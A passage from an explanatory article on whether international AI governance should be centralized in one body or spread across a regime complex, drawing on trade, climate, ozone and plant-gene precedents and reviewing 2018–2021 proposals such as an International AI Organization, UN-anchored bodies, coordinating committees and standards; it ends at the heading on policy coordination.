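# One international body for AI or many: the debate over centralized and fragmented governance

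## Central bodies, fragmentation and regime complexes

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the rules, standards and organizations through which states, companies and other groups try to steer the technology across borders. No single organization is in charge. Between 2018 and 2021, as governments began to act, scholars argued over whether one should be. Some wanted a central international body for AI, roughly like the one for trade. Others thought a looser collection of institutions, many of which already existed, would do as well or better. Both camps took their concepts from older research on trade, pollution and crop seeds.

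The basic unit in that research is the regime. The political scientist Stephen Krasner gave the usual definition in 1983: the principles, norms, rules and decision procedures around which states' expectations converge in one area of international relations. A regime is more than an organization. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a headquarters and a staff, but the trade regime also includes norms such as most-favored-nation treatment, under which a member must treat all other members equally.

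Centralization is the degree to which governance of an issue lies under one umbrella institution. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) apply the concept to AI, using trade as an example of a highly centralized field and the environment as an example of a fragmented one. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) use the same two examples in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Trade is near the centralized end because the WTO is its main institution, and WTO rules carry enough weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Even trade is not wholly centralized, since countries also sign bilateral deals.

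Environmental governance, by contrast, is highly fragmented. Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, put the number of multilateral environmental agreements in force at more than 700. Most developed independently, with different members and subjects. The United Nations has an environment programme, but the treaties are not subordinate to it when they overlap. Some scholars have long wanted a world environment organization to bring the agreements together, while opponents dismiss the idea as "organizational tinkering" and see benefits in the looser arrangement.

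Fragmentation describes a patchwork of institutions on one issue that differ in scope, membership and often rules. Biermann and colleagues also treat it as relative. Fully universal arrangements, in which every relevant country is subject to the same framework, takes part in the same decisions and accepts the same core commitments, are hard to find. Even the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which had 193 parties when they wrote, lacked the United States and Somalia. How fragmented a field looks also depends on how broadly the observer defines it. Protection of the ozone layer, for example, looks much less fragmented than environmental governance as a whole.

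### The case of plant genetic resources

A regime complex falls between a single regime and a scatter of treaties. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term for a set of partially overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no hierarchy among them. Its case study was the control of seeds, plant extracts and the genetic information in them.

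For most of history, anyone could take a cutting or a handful of seed, and nobody owned the genes. Lawyers later called this the "common heritage of mankind". Then commercial breeding and, from the 1970s, genetic engineering made plant genes look valuable. Companies in rich countries wanted intellectual property rights in "worked" material, the plants and products that people had bred or engineered. Poorer countries with great natural diversity first resisted such rights. By the late 1980s, many had changed their minds and wanted sovereign ownership of the "raw" material found in the wild, along with a share of whatever others earned from it. Companies and countries pursued these demands through five regimes, each with its own clientele, rather than in one negotiation.

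| Regime | Who shaped it | Its approach to plant genes |
|---|---|---|
| UPOV, the convention on new plant varieties (1961) | Plant breeders | Breeders hold a limited property right in the varieties they create |
| Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a UN agency, with its Undertaking of 1983 | Agriculture ministries | All plant genes, raw or worked, are common heritage; from 1991, subject to state sovereignty |
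| CGIAR, a network with large gene banks | Crop research centers | Samples are open to everyone |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | Environment ministries | States own raw genetic resources, and users should share the benefits |
| TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (1994) | Trade negotiators and intellectual property lawyers | Members must protect new plant varieties with patents or an effective system of their own |

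The sharpest conflict was between TRIPS and the biodiversity convention. TRIPS strengthened the rights of whoever developed a product from a plant. The biodiversity convention obliged its parties to work toward sharing the profits fairly with the country the plant came from, and some of its language could support the view that intellectual property must give way to conservation and development. The two agreements had broadly the same members, although the United States opposed the sharing clauses and did not ratify the convention. A government could send its environment ministry to one forum and its trade ministry to the other, and end up with conflicting commitments.

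Inside one country a court or a parliament would sort this out. Internationally nobody had the authority. The WTO carried more political weight than the biodiversity convention, but in law the two stood on an equal plane. International law does have doctrines for such conflicts, for instance that a later treaty prevails over an earlier one, or a specific rule over a general one. Raustiala and Victor found them too vague in practice to end the arguments. Nor could the negotiators start again, because each new text had to fit around rules already in force elsewhere. (The negotiators of the ozone treaties, by contrast, had begun with a clean slate and could write precise rules with firm timetables.)

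Governments therefore wrote broad language that each side could read its own way and put off the details. The TRIPS clause on plant varieties was to be reviewed by 1998, but the review had barely begun at the end of 2003. In later treaties, governments argued over "savings clauses", provisions meant to shield one agreement from another. Some of the inconsistency was deliberate, because an obvious conflict between two sets of rules forces the subject back onto the agenda. Developing countries used the FAO Undertaking and then the biodiversity convention in this way. Raustiala and Victor also saw frequent forum shopping, in which states take their demands to whichever venue favors them.

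Governments did eventually resolve one of these conflicts, which concerned gene banks. The banks had built their collections on open access, which the biodiversity convention undercut. Their managers considered separating samples collected before 1992 from those collected later, but modern crops descend from dozens of strains, and tracing each improvement to a country and a date was close to impossible. After about a decade of trial and argument, governments negotiated a new FAO treaty in the early 2000s. It created a common pool of 35 food crops and 29 feed crops, and anyone who sells a product based on material from the pool pays a percentage of the profits into a conservation fund. The dispute over benefits continued for material outside the pool.

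This is a single case, and Raustiala and Victor call it unusually intricate. The world moved from common heritage to property rights within a few decades, largely along lines that American firms wanted, so the case does not show that overlapping institutions bring governance to a standstill. The overlap did leave unsettled who should get the money.

### Flexible, or merely disorderly?

Victor later worked with Robert Keohane, one of the founders of the study of regimes, to apply the concept to climate change, a much bigger problem. Their paper *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010) describes climate governance as a loosely coupled set of regimes with no comprehensive one above it. The set includes the UN's framework convention on climate change, the panel of scientists that assesses the evidence, the World Bank and the G20 group of large economies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning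 a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a longer list that includes the Green Climate Fund, a coalition of cities and a private alliance of financial firms.

Keohane and Victor think this outcome was likely from the start. Climate change is several problems, which call for different kinds of regulation. States want different things, and many expected to gain too little from a comprehensive deal to make the necessary concessions. Once governments had invested in separate institutions at different times, they were reluctant to give them up.

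Keohane and Victor also think a regime complex has advantages. States willing to link their carbon markets can go ahead without waiting for the rest, and can change the rules as they learn. This flexibility matters most where uncertainty is high. But they claim these advantages only over the comprehensive regimes that are politically feasible, not over an ideal one. They warn that dispersed institutions can also produce chaos, create more points at which someone can block a decision, and end in gridlock. They say a good regime complex has parts that fit together, holds its members accountable, secures reasonable compliance, gives investors clear rules, survives shocks and keeps up with the science. They rated the actual climate complex low on all of these criteria, so their case is for a better complex than the one that existed.

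Biermann and colleagues distinguish better fragmented systems from worse ones by sorting them into three types, based on how closely the institutions are tied together, whether their core norms conflict, and whether the major players support the same institutions.

- *Synergistic fragmentation*: one core institution includes nearly everyone, and the others fit closely around it. Ozone is their example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 govern all the later amendments, and although fewer countries have joined the amendments than the protocol, no significant institution works on the problem outside this framework.
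- *Cooperative fragmentation*: the ties are looser and some important players stay outside the core, but there is no open conflict. Climate governance in 2009 fitted this description best. The United States belonged to the framework convention and had refused to ratify its Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for industrialized countries.
- *Conflictive fragmentation*: the institutions are hardly connected, their norms clash, and rival coalitions stand behind them. Here the example is again plant genetic resources, with the biodiversity convention on one side and TRIPS on the other.

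These are ideal types, and a real field can show more than one. Biermann and colleagues also saw hints of conflict in climate governance, notably in the Asia-Pacific Partnership, an American-backed initiative that departed from key features of the UN regime.

Biermann and colleagues are more doubtful than Keohane and Victor about the value of flexibility. They argue that a small group may reach a deal quickly, but the deal will suit that group, and others may not follow. The Montreal Protocol began as a quick agreement among rich countries. Two years later, only three of the 13 developing countries whose use of ozone-destroying chemicals seemed to be rising fastest had joined (Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela). China and India joined after the parties had changed the treaty's basic structure. This history could also support starting with a small group, since that group wrote rules and the holdouts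 joined once the terms improved. Biermann and colleagues reply that developing countries contributed little to the ozone problem at first, so there was time to bring them in, whereas their share of the climate problem was large from the outset. They also cite economic models in which a fragmented climate regime costs more for the same result, because the deep cuts fall on fewer countries.

### Rival definitions and loaded words

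The best-known positive case for many centers of decision is the case for polycentric governance, in which independent centers at different scales can experiment and learn from one another. The scholar most associated with it is Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, Ostrom (2012) argues that a single global policy alone is unlikely to create enough trust. Polycentric governance overlaps with the idea of a regime complex, which Raustiala and Victor first described as a set of international institutions, but it also includes cities and local communities.

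Zelli and van Asselt (2013), in the *Introduction* to a special issue on institutional fragmentation, treat regime complexes and polycentricity as alternative framings of the same phenomenon. Such framings are rarely neutral. Biermann and colleagues, who want "fragmentation" to be a value-free term, note that other writers call much the same thing "division of labor" or "multiplicity" when it doesn't worry them and "treaty congestion" when it does. They avoid "decentralization" because it presupposes a center. Cihon and colleagues add that "decentralization" sounds positive to some readers and "fragmentation" negative.

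The definition of a regime complex can itself favor one side of the debate. Cihon and colleagues use a strict one from Amandine Orsini, Jean-Frédéric Morin and Oran Young, which requires three or more regimes on a common issue, with overlapping members and interactions that are at least potentially problematic. The Carnegie Endowment's looser definition, a "collage of overlapping multilateral arrangements" that facilitate cooperation, includes a benefit instead. Almost any field with many international arrangements would meet it. Two treaties in open conflict would not meet the strict definition, because it requires a third regime. Authors who disagree about whether regime complexes work may therefore be using the term differently.

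### The bodies that touched AI in 2018 and 2019

AI governance, too, began with existing institutions already in place. At the end of this period, Cihon and colleagues found a wide range of UN institutions doing some work on AI, including the International Labour Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Working groups and early rules had appeared in the International Organization for Standardization and in the UN agencies for shipping and civil aviation. Tallberg and colleagues note that parties to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic had amended it in 2015 to add provisions on autonomous vehicles. States were also negotiating over lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

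Two UN efforts aimed at coordination. The board of the heads of UN bodies had a mandate to draft a system-wide strategy on AI capacity building, and a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation was collecting common principles. Outside the UN, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, agreed on AI principles in 2019. Canada and France had proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. After the G7 turned it down in 2019, the talks moved to the OECD.

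Cihon and colleagues doubted that this arrangement would achieve much, because many of the organizations had only partial membership, had been founded for other purposes and had no effective means of enforcement. Tallberg and colleagues later classed the arrangement as strongly decentralized and as a regime complex.

It is less clear whether the patchwork concerned a single issue. Some critics held that AI is a collection of disparate technologies with different risks. If so, AI gives labor statistics, ship navigation and weapons no new reason to share an institution. Cihon and colleagues found this objection important but not entirely convincing. Energy and the environment also have blurred boundaries, and countries run ministries for both. A central body could also cover only part of AI, such as military uses or large-scale computing hardware, and leave the rest to existing institutions.

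## Early proposals for a global AI organization or a coordinating committee, 2018–2021

Researchers were proposing a single international body for AI before the OECD agreed on its AI principles. In *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, Chidambaram (2017) called for one regulator for all applications of AI. More detailed designs followed over the next few years. Some centered on a new organization, others on a committee to coordinate existing bodies, and one relied on existing technical standards bodies.

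### A new organization that starts soft

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization (IAIO), an intergovernmental body that would also involve experts from industry and universities. They argued that one country's AI rules affect other countries, and that anyone subject to several sets of rules may face conflicting requirements. They wanted cooperation to begin early because states that have already adopted different policies cannot easily withdraw them without political damage.

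Most of Erdélyi and Goldsmith's argument concerns how much power to give the IAIO. Following the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, they define hard law as legally binding obligations that are precise, or can be made precise, and that a third party is given the job of interpreting and enforcing. Soft law is weaker on at least one of these points. AI seemed to call for hard law because violations would be difficult to detect and because states would have strong incentives to cheat, since AI could shift the balance of power among them. They thought an organization with "binding legislative, dispute resolution, and enforcement authority" would suit the problem better in the long run.

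They also thought that states would not agree to a strong organization, because AI was new, it touched on national security, and nobody had settled what exactly to regulate. They therefore proposed that the IAIO start informally, with non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards, and perhaps acquire more authority later. Their precedent was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which gradually turned into the WTO. But they also cited the Basel Committee, through which banking supervisors cooperate, as a body that had succeeded by staying informal. The trade example therefore shows that an informal arrangement can gain authority, but the IAIO might not. Rivalry and security concerns were the main reasons both to want a strong organization and for states to refuse one, and those concerns might not fade over time.

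Revising the paper two years later, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, no longer insisted on a new body. There was now a rudimentary set of institutions where they had earlier seen a void, and they thought it counterproductive to add another if an existing one could do the job. They considered four candidates:

- The OECD's new AI Policy Observatory had a parent organization with a good record of setting standards, but it would have to find a way to represent the whole world.
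- UNESCO was already global, though its AI project seemed narrower and dealt with ethics.
- A roundtable hosted in Dubai might appeal to countries that distrusted Western-led forums.
- The Global Partnership on AI, as the panel proposed by Canada and France was now called, was still too undefined to judge.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith ruled out the G7 and the G20, which they preferred to keep as quick, informal groups with a wider agenda. They still wanted one intergovernmental body in the lead. (The name IAIO returned in GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, where it means a body that certifies compliance with international standards.)

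### Three bodies under the United Nations

In February 2019 researchers at Cambridge and Oxford sent *A Proposal for International AI Governance* (Kemp, Cihon et al., 2019) to the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. They wanted a "dedicated, legitimate and well-resourced regime" anchored in the UN, arguing that existing initiatives were fragmented in membership and function and left gaps in areas such as AI-enabled surveillance and cyberwarfare. They also wanted the regime to prepare for AI that could match an average person at most economically relevant tasks, since AI's long-term effects might be much larger than its present ones.

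They suggested three components:

- *A coordinator and catalyser of international AI law* would bring existing efforts into line and prompt new treaties on neglected issues. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had done this for the environment, including the ozone convention of 1985. New institutions could also come together under an umbrella, as trade agreements did under the WTO.
- *An Intergovernmental Panel on AI* would measure and forecast the progress and effects of AI, with a full assessment every three years and quicker reports on special issues. The Canadian and French panel could grow into this role.
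- *A UN AI Research Organisation*, with pooled government money, would build AI for public purposes such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It could also do basic research under the safest conditions possible.

States would share votes with representatives of other important groups, as in the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers vote alongside governments. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, according to *Solutions for frontier AI safety* (2026).

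Kemp and colleagues left the regime's legal form open. It could be a specialized agency like the World Health Organization, a related organization like the WTO, or a subsidiary body like UNEP. These bodies have very different powers. The WTO can rule on disputes between its members, while UNEP has no such authority over environmental treaties. A body like UNEP would give AI governance a central organization but might not reduce its fragmentation.

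Some of this vagueness may be because Kemp and colleagues were responding to an open call for evidence. In a comment on a copy of their text on the Effective Altruism Forum, the executive director of the Cambridge center wrote that such submissions tend to make "sensible, noncontroversial recommendations" and that open calls are a poor way to influence policy in very concrete ways.

### The UN panel's three architectures

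*The Age of Digital Interdependence*, published by the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in June 2019, covers digital technology in general, including AI. The panel put the number of mechanisms for digital cooperation at over a thousand, up from the 680 that the UN had counted in 2014. These mechanisms overlapped so much that small countries and firms had no simple way to take part. For instance, one body might treat data as a question of technical standards, another as a question of trade, and a third as a question of human rights.

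The panel's members disagreed on a remedy. Some thought existing agencies only needed more capacity to carry out their mandates. The report therefore offers three options as a starting point for consultations.

**Internet Governance Forum Plus** would extend the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened meeting place for governments, companies and civil society. Critics complained that the forum produced few results anyone could act on. The new version would have an advisory group to choose each year's main issues, a "cooperation accelerator" to bring coalitions together, and an observatory and help desk for governments that need advice. A "policy incubator" would look for gaps in regulation and draft proposals for other bodies to adopt. The secretariat would be linked to the office of the UN Secretary-General.

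The **distributed co-governance architecture** is modeled on the engineering groups that run the technical side of the internet. People with an interest in an issue would form their own network and design voluntary norms, which governments could turn into law. Longer-lasting platforms would support the networks. A "network of networks" would hold an annual forum and coordinate loosely, with no power to bind anyone.

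Under the digital commons architecture, each line of work, such as AI in health or agriculture, would have its own lead organization, which could be a UN agency, an industry group or a university consortium. Participants would meet annually to compare results and publish guidance, and there would be a small secretariat inside the UN.

Internet Governance Forum Plus is the most centralized of the three options, since it places the discussion in one forum with a UN mandate. The distributed architecture is the least centralized, and the digital commons falls in between because many organizations lead the work but report to one meeting. The differences are modest, since all three options leave binding decisions to governments and none resembles the WTO or a dedicated agency for AI. The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation asked the Secretary-General to start consultations quickly and to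 aim for a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation" by the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020.

### Committees to coordinate everyone else

In *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI and Robotics*, Wallach and Marchant (2018) proposed a global governance coordinating committee for AI and robotics, with national or regional committees alongside it. They had proposed such committees for new technologies in the United States in 2015. They compared the committees to an orchestra conductor, who plays none of the instruments. The global committee could belong to the UN or be a new non-governmental organization.

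The case for a coordinating committee starts from what Marchant calls the pacing problem: technology is speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts are slowing down. Many organizations had responded with their own guidelines and research, mostly in isolation. A committee would collect these efforts, point out gaps and contradictions, warn of new problems and bring the relevant groups together to negotiate solutions. It should not take over any organization's authority, because organizations that feared losing theirs would stay away.

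The committee would favor soft law, which can be written quickly but is hard to enforce. Wallach and Marchant propose enforcing it indirectly. If a company publicly commits to a code of practice promoted by the committee and then breaks it, the US Federal Trade Commission can treat this as deceiving consumers and take action. Courts can use a recognized standard to judge whether a company took due care. Insurers can make compliance a condition of coverage, as some had begun to do for firms working with nanotechnology. Governments and large companies can refuse to buy products that do not meet the standard, and journals and funding agencies have similar leverage over researchers.

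These methods depend on national law and on buyers or insurers who care whether companies follow the code. A company that never signed the code would break no promise by ignoring it, though a court or an insurer could still hold it to the code. Wallach and Marchant left the committee's funding, staffing and relation to government for later negotiation. As a first step, they proposed a Global Congress to set preliminary guidelines on when organizations may deploy algorithms whose workings nobody can fully explain. An International Congress for the Governance of AI met in March 2021 with Wallach as lead organizer, according to a transcript from the Carnegie Council (2021).

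By then Wallach had also helped design a committee for the G20. *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach, 2020), a paper for the group of think tanks that advises the G20, proposed a permanent committee of heads of state and government and important non-state representatives during Saudi Arabia's presidency. Several of the committee's units share names with parts of Internet Governance Forum Plus, including the cooperation accelerator and the policy incubator. Countries outside the G20 would take part through a formal consultation process with its own secretariat.

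The brief, published by the Global Solutions Initiative, describes the committee as a "metagovernor" that links other institutions. The committee would have no direct enforcement authority and would issue no new governance instruments, but it could help prepare and negotiate treaties. In practice, it would therefore be hard to keep coordinating rules separate from making them.

Jelinek and colleagues accept that dispersed governance is good at spotting problems and finding solutions that suit local conditions. They argue that it stops working when states retreat into digital nationalism, and that AI therefore needs global coordination. They acknowledge that this rivalry between states would also make it harder for the G20 to agree on a committee. They expect resistance from the larger powers and from business groups with privileged access to the G20, and hope that middle powers will support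 the idea. As a fallback, they propose a voluntary forum that would not require reforming the G20.

### Standards without a new institution

Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, doubted that a new institution was necessary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) were already developing AI standards. Such bodies publish specifications that experts have agreed on by consensus. Some describe a product, such as how a system should fail safely, and others a process, such as how a laboratory manages risk. Standards bodies had spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries.

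Standards are formally voluntary, but they gain force when treaties refer to them, governments write them into law or purchasing rules, or customers demand them. Cihon expected AI standards to have further benefits. If countries compete for AI companies by regulating lightly, a shared standard could limit how far they loosen their rules. A laboratory that commits to a standard also reveals something about its practices without publishing its research, which could build trust among competitors.

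The method leaves a large gap in basic research, where the risks may be greatest. Markets reward standards that help to sell products, but do little to encourage standards for research that is far from any sale. In 2019 ISO's work was mainly about market efficiency and IEEE's about ethics, and leading AI laboratories were absent from both. Cihon therefore urged laboratories and researchers to join the committees or to draft safety standards themselves and hand them over. A few months later Cihon (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, called standards a "first step".

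### Making rules or coordinating those who make them

| Design | Who takes part | Main task | Binding powers | Relation to existing bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (2018) | States, with experts from industry and universities | Set standards for national policies | None at first, possibly later | New lead body; in the 2020 version, perhaps an existing one |
| UN-anchored regime (2019) | States and other groups, both with votes | Coordinate AI law, assess AI, do research | Left open | Coordinates existing treaties and agencies, fills gaps |
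| Internet Governance Forum Plus (2019) | Governments, companies, civil society | Discuss policy and draft norms | None | Extends an existing UN forum |
| Distributed co-governance (2019) | Networks that form themselves | Design voluntary norms | None | Adds networks to existing mechanisms |
| Digital commons (2019) | Lead organizations and partners | Learn from practice, publish guidance | None | Existing organizations can lead the work |
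| Governance coordinating committees (2018) | All interested groups | Monitor, convene, find gaps | None; indirect enforcement | Support other bodies without replacing them |
| International standards (2019) | Experts in standards committees | Write product and process standards | None, unless governments adopt them | Uses ISO, IEEE and similar bodies |
| G20 committee (2020) | Heads of government and non-state representatives | Coordinate other institutions | None | Umbrella role inside the G20 |

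The designs differ in structure partly because their authors had different tasks in mind. Wallach and Marchant wanted a coordinating committee, which can work from a small secretariat and needs no treaty. Erdélyi and Goldsmith ultimately wanted a regulator that settles disputes between states. States would have to give up some authority to it, which requires a formal agreement and a permanent organization. The two pairs hardly disagreed about the first few years, when both wanted a forum with wide participation and non-binding guidelines. Erdélyi and Goldsmith called the coordinating committees "a similar idea".

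A central structure can be limited to coordination. *Foundations for the future* (2021), a paper on building institutions for AI governance, treats the coordinator as a separate role and counts the UN and the G20 among the organizations that fill it. In the G20 brief, Jelinek and colleagues describe the committee they propose as a form of centralization, but they leave most rule-making to others. Cihon, by contrast, proposes international rules without a new central body. This helps explain how Cihon could co-write the UN proposal in February 2019 and publish the case for existing standards bodies in April. Standards committees would specify how to build and test AI systems, while the UN bodies would work on treaties, forecasts and public research.

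How much a coordinator can achieve depends on the problem that fragmentation causes. An information clearinghouse would help if organizations duplicate each other's work because they don't know about it. But governments already knew about the conflict over plant genes. A coordinating committee could have mapped that conflict but would have had no authority to settle it. Erdélyi and Goldsmith envisaged a body with that authority but saw no consensus among states for creating one.

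## The 2020 papers by Cihon, Maas and Kemp

A year after co-writing the UN proposal, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp presented *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* at a conference in New York. The paper did not recommend a central body. According to them, nobody had yet examined what the history of international cooperation suggests about centralizing AI governance. They tried to answer that question in the conference paper and then in a longer journal article, *Fragmentation and the Future* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), which *Global Policy* published that December.

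Cihon, Maas and Kemp drew up six considerations, illustrated each with episodes from the history of other regimes, and asked how it would apply to AI. They weighed centralization in the abstract, leaving aside the details of any particular design. They thought the question urgent because early choices tend to last, even from one treaty to the next. The Kyoto Protocol borrowed its system of targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol, which had taken it from an earlier convention on air pollution, and most countries still frame their climate pledges that way.

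| Consideration | Verdict on centralization | Main precedent | Application to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political power | For | Fear of WTO rules shapes environmental treaties | A strong body could act on forecasts of new problems |
| Efficiency and participation | For | Hundreds of environmental treaties are costly to follow | Civil society cannot attend every meeting, while companies can |
| Slowness and brittleness | Against | Trade rounds grew much longer as membership grew | AI may change faster than an institution's mandate |
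| Breadth and depth | Against | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join | Leading military powers resist limits on military AI |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Rich countries moved intellectual property talks to the WTO | Campaigners may take autonomous weapons to a new forum |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Trade agreements merged into the WTO over decades | AI initiatives coordinate loosely, perhaps too slowly |

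The journal article also applies these trade-offs to high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### Political power

Cihon and colleagues expect a single institution with authority over rules and knowledge to have more influence over states and rival organizations than several small ones would. Their main evidence is the WTO's "chilling effect" on environmental treaties, for which they cite the political scientist Robyn Eckersley. In *The Big Chill* (2004), Eckersley finds that trade rules limit these treaties, though "mostly in subtle rather than direct ways".

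*The WTO and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Eckersley, 2003), an earlier conference version, explains how. On top of most-favored-nation treatment, WTO members must treat imports no worse than similar domestic goods. A ban, a quota or even a label that discriminates against some imports breaks these rules unless it fits an exemption for health or conservation. Trade panels had traditionally read the exemptions narrowly. In one well-known case, a panel ruled that the United States could not ban Mexican tuna caught by methods that killed many dolphins, because the American law concerned how the tuna was caught and the tuna itself was the same. Anyone negotiating an environmental treaty therefore has to show that it is compatible with trade rules, while trade negotiators have no such duty toward environmental treaties.

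When Eckersley wrote, nobody had brought a formal WTO case against an environmental treaty, although about 20 of the roughly 200 major ones used trade restrictions. The lack of cases could mean that the threat was empty, or that negotiators had already left out whatever a WTO member might challenge. IATP's *Towards Coherent Environmental and Economic Governance* offers some evidence for the second explanation. It reports that fear of the WTO hampered talks on genetically modified organisms and persistent pollutants, though IATP campaigns on trade policy.

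Even if the chill is real, it may have little to do with centralization. According to Eckersley, the WTO is influential because it attracts members with access to larger markets and disciplines them through a dispute system backed by trade retaliation. An AI organization could be just as centralized without having either. The chill was also a setback for everyone who wanted stronger environmental treaties. A comparably powerful AI body could constrain organizations that deal with labor or human rights in the same way, which would be good or bad depending on whose rules are better.

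Cihon and colleagues use the case of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases found in cooling equipment, to show what happens without a central authority. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, so manufacturers needed substitutes. HFCs do not damage ozone, but they strongly warm the climate. At the time, the protocol covered only substances that harm ozone, according to UNIDO's *The Montreal Protocol Evolves To Fight Climate Change* (2023). It therefore encouraged the use of gases that worsened climate change, a problem covered by another environmental treaty. According to IISD's *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force, Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming* (2019), the Montreal process itself created the need for a correction.

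That correction was the Kigali Amendment. Governments adopted it on 15 October 2016, according to UNEP's *Kigali Story*, though Cihon and colleagues date it to 2015. It entered into force on 1 January 2019. It commits all countries to cut HFCs by more than 80 percent over 30 years. Rich countries agreed to start by 2019. Most developing countries agreed to a freeze starting in 2024, and a group including India, Pakistan and the Gulf states agreed to one starting in 2028 (IISD 2016).

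So the conflict lasted almost three decades, and resolving it will take about as long again. This is good evidence that fragmentation has drawbacks, but weaker evidence for a central body, because the members of the Montreal Protocol eventually fixed the problem by amending their own treaty. Within its own field, the ozone regime is also about as centralized as any regime. Its fault was a narrow mandate, under which a gas that spared the ozone layer counted as a success. A central AI body responsible for only part of the field could make a similar mistake.

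### Efficiency and participation

Centralization also saves money, because states can avoid paying several secretariats for similar work. They also have fewer meetings to attend and fewer reports to write. Environmental governance is split among many treaties, a condition lawyers call treaty congestion. Each treaty has its own meetings in its own city, its own monitoring and its own reporting forms. This is a nuisance for rich countries, but a poor country with a small diplomatic service may be unable to participate fully.

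Cihon and colleagues already saw this in AI governance. Meetings took place at the same time in different parts of the world, so civil society groups had to choose among them. Every organization that took up AI also needed its own machine learning experts, who were scarce and expensive. Cihon and colleagues feared that AI companies would keep attending meetings and sharing their expertise while their critics stayed away, making it easier for the companies to capture the regulators.

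Cihon, Maas and Kemp give no figures for these costs, though it is hard to dispute that having many forums raises them. The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation had made the same complaint on behalf of small countries and firms. Even in a single forum, a small delegation that can attend every session may have little influence on the result. Poor states can also lose influence for reasons unrelated to travel budgets. *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) argues that American, Chinese and UN-led models of AI governance now compete, and that states with limited capacity have less room to shape their own policy. A central body would relieve that pressure only if the large powers joined it and gave up their rival projects.

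### Breadth and depth

Cihon and colleagues think it is hard for an international agreement both to include many states (breadth) and to demand much of them (depth). Their example is the Paris Agreement of 2015. Negotiators expected the US Senate to refuse to ratify a treaty with strong obligations, so they settled on "pledge and review", in which countries announce their own targets and report on them, with few legal duties. This allowed the American president to join without the Senate, but it made the agreement weaker for every other country too, and the United States later withdrew.

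This is a particular problem for a central institution, which is meant to be strong and include everyone. Cihon and colleagues expect that it would have to limit its membership or weaken its rules. Judging by their record on landmines and cyberwarfare, the states that lead in AI are among those most likely to refuse strong rules. Separate agreements might achieve more, because a major power could sign the ones it could accept. Autonomous weapons, for example, could be covered by one treaty on testing standards, another on liability and a third on limits to their use.

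The climate precedent for this approach is the Asia-Pacific Partnership, which Biermann and colleagues had seen as a sign of conflict. Some scholars credit it with bypassing a deadlock in the UN talks, because it obtained commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. But those commitments were voluntary, so the partnership brought in more countries without committing them to much.

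Other research suggests that the trade-off is less strict than the Paris example implies. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested it on more than 200 global environmental treaties, using ratifications as the measure of participation. They divided depth into parts, because a treaty can be demanding in several ways:

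- *Specific obligations*, such as numerical targets, reduced participation. They are costly to meet, and failures are easy to see.
- *Monitoring and enforcement* had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected them to put states off.
- *Dispute settlement* increased participation. It gives members set procedures for resolving conflicts and reliable information about what the others are doing.
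- *Assistance*, such as money or technology for poorer members, increased participation substantially.

The Montreal Protocol shows how incentives can combine broad membership with deep commitments. Industrialized countries pay into a fund that helps other countries replace the banned chemicals. The treaty also restricts trade with non-members, which Eckersley calls a powerful incentive to join. By 2003 only 11 states had not ratified the ozone treaties.

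Bernauer and colleagues also cite a formal model by Michael Gilligan in which the trade-off arises only if all members must set their policy at the same level. The Kigali schedule avoids this within a single treaty by using different starting dates. An AI agreement could likewise require more from countries with leading developers, or reserve some benefit for members, such as access to the public research organization that Kemp and colleagues proposed.

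These results may not carry over to AI. Bernauer and colleagues could study only treaties that governments had concluded, and they acknowledge that the hardest problems may never result in a treaty. States that ratified these treaties expecting inspections of chemicals or fisheries might also be less willing to let inspectors examine military software. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that a central AI body would have to give up monitoring to attract members.

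### Policy coordination

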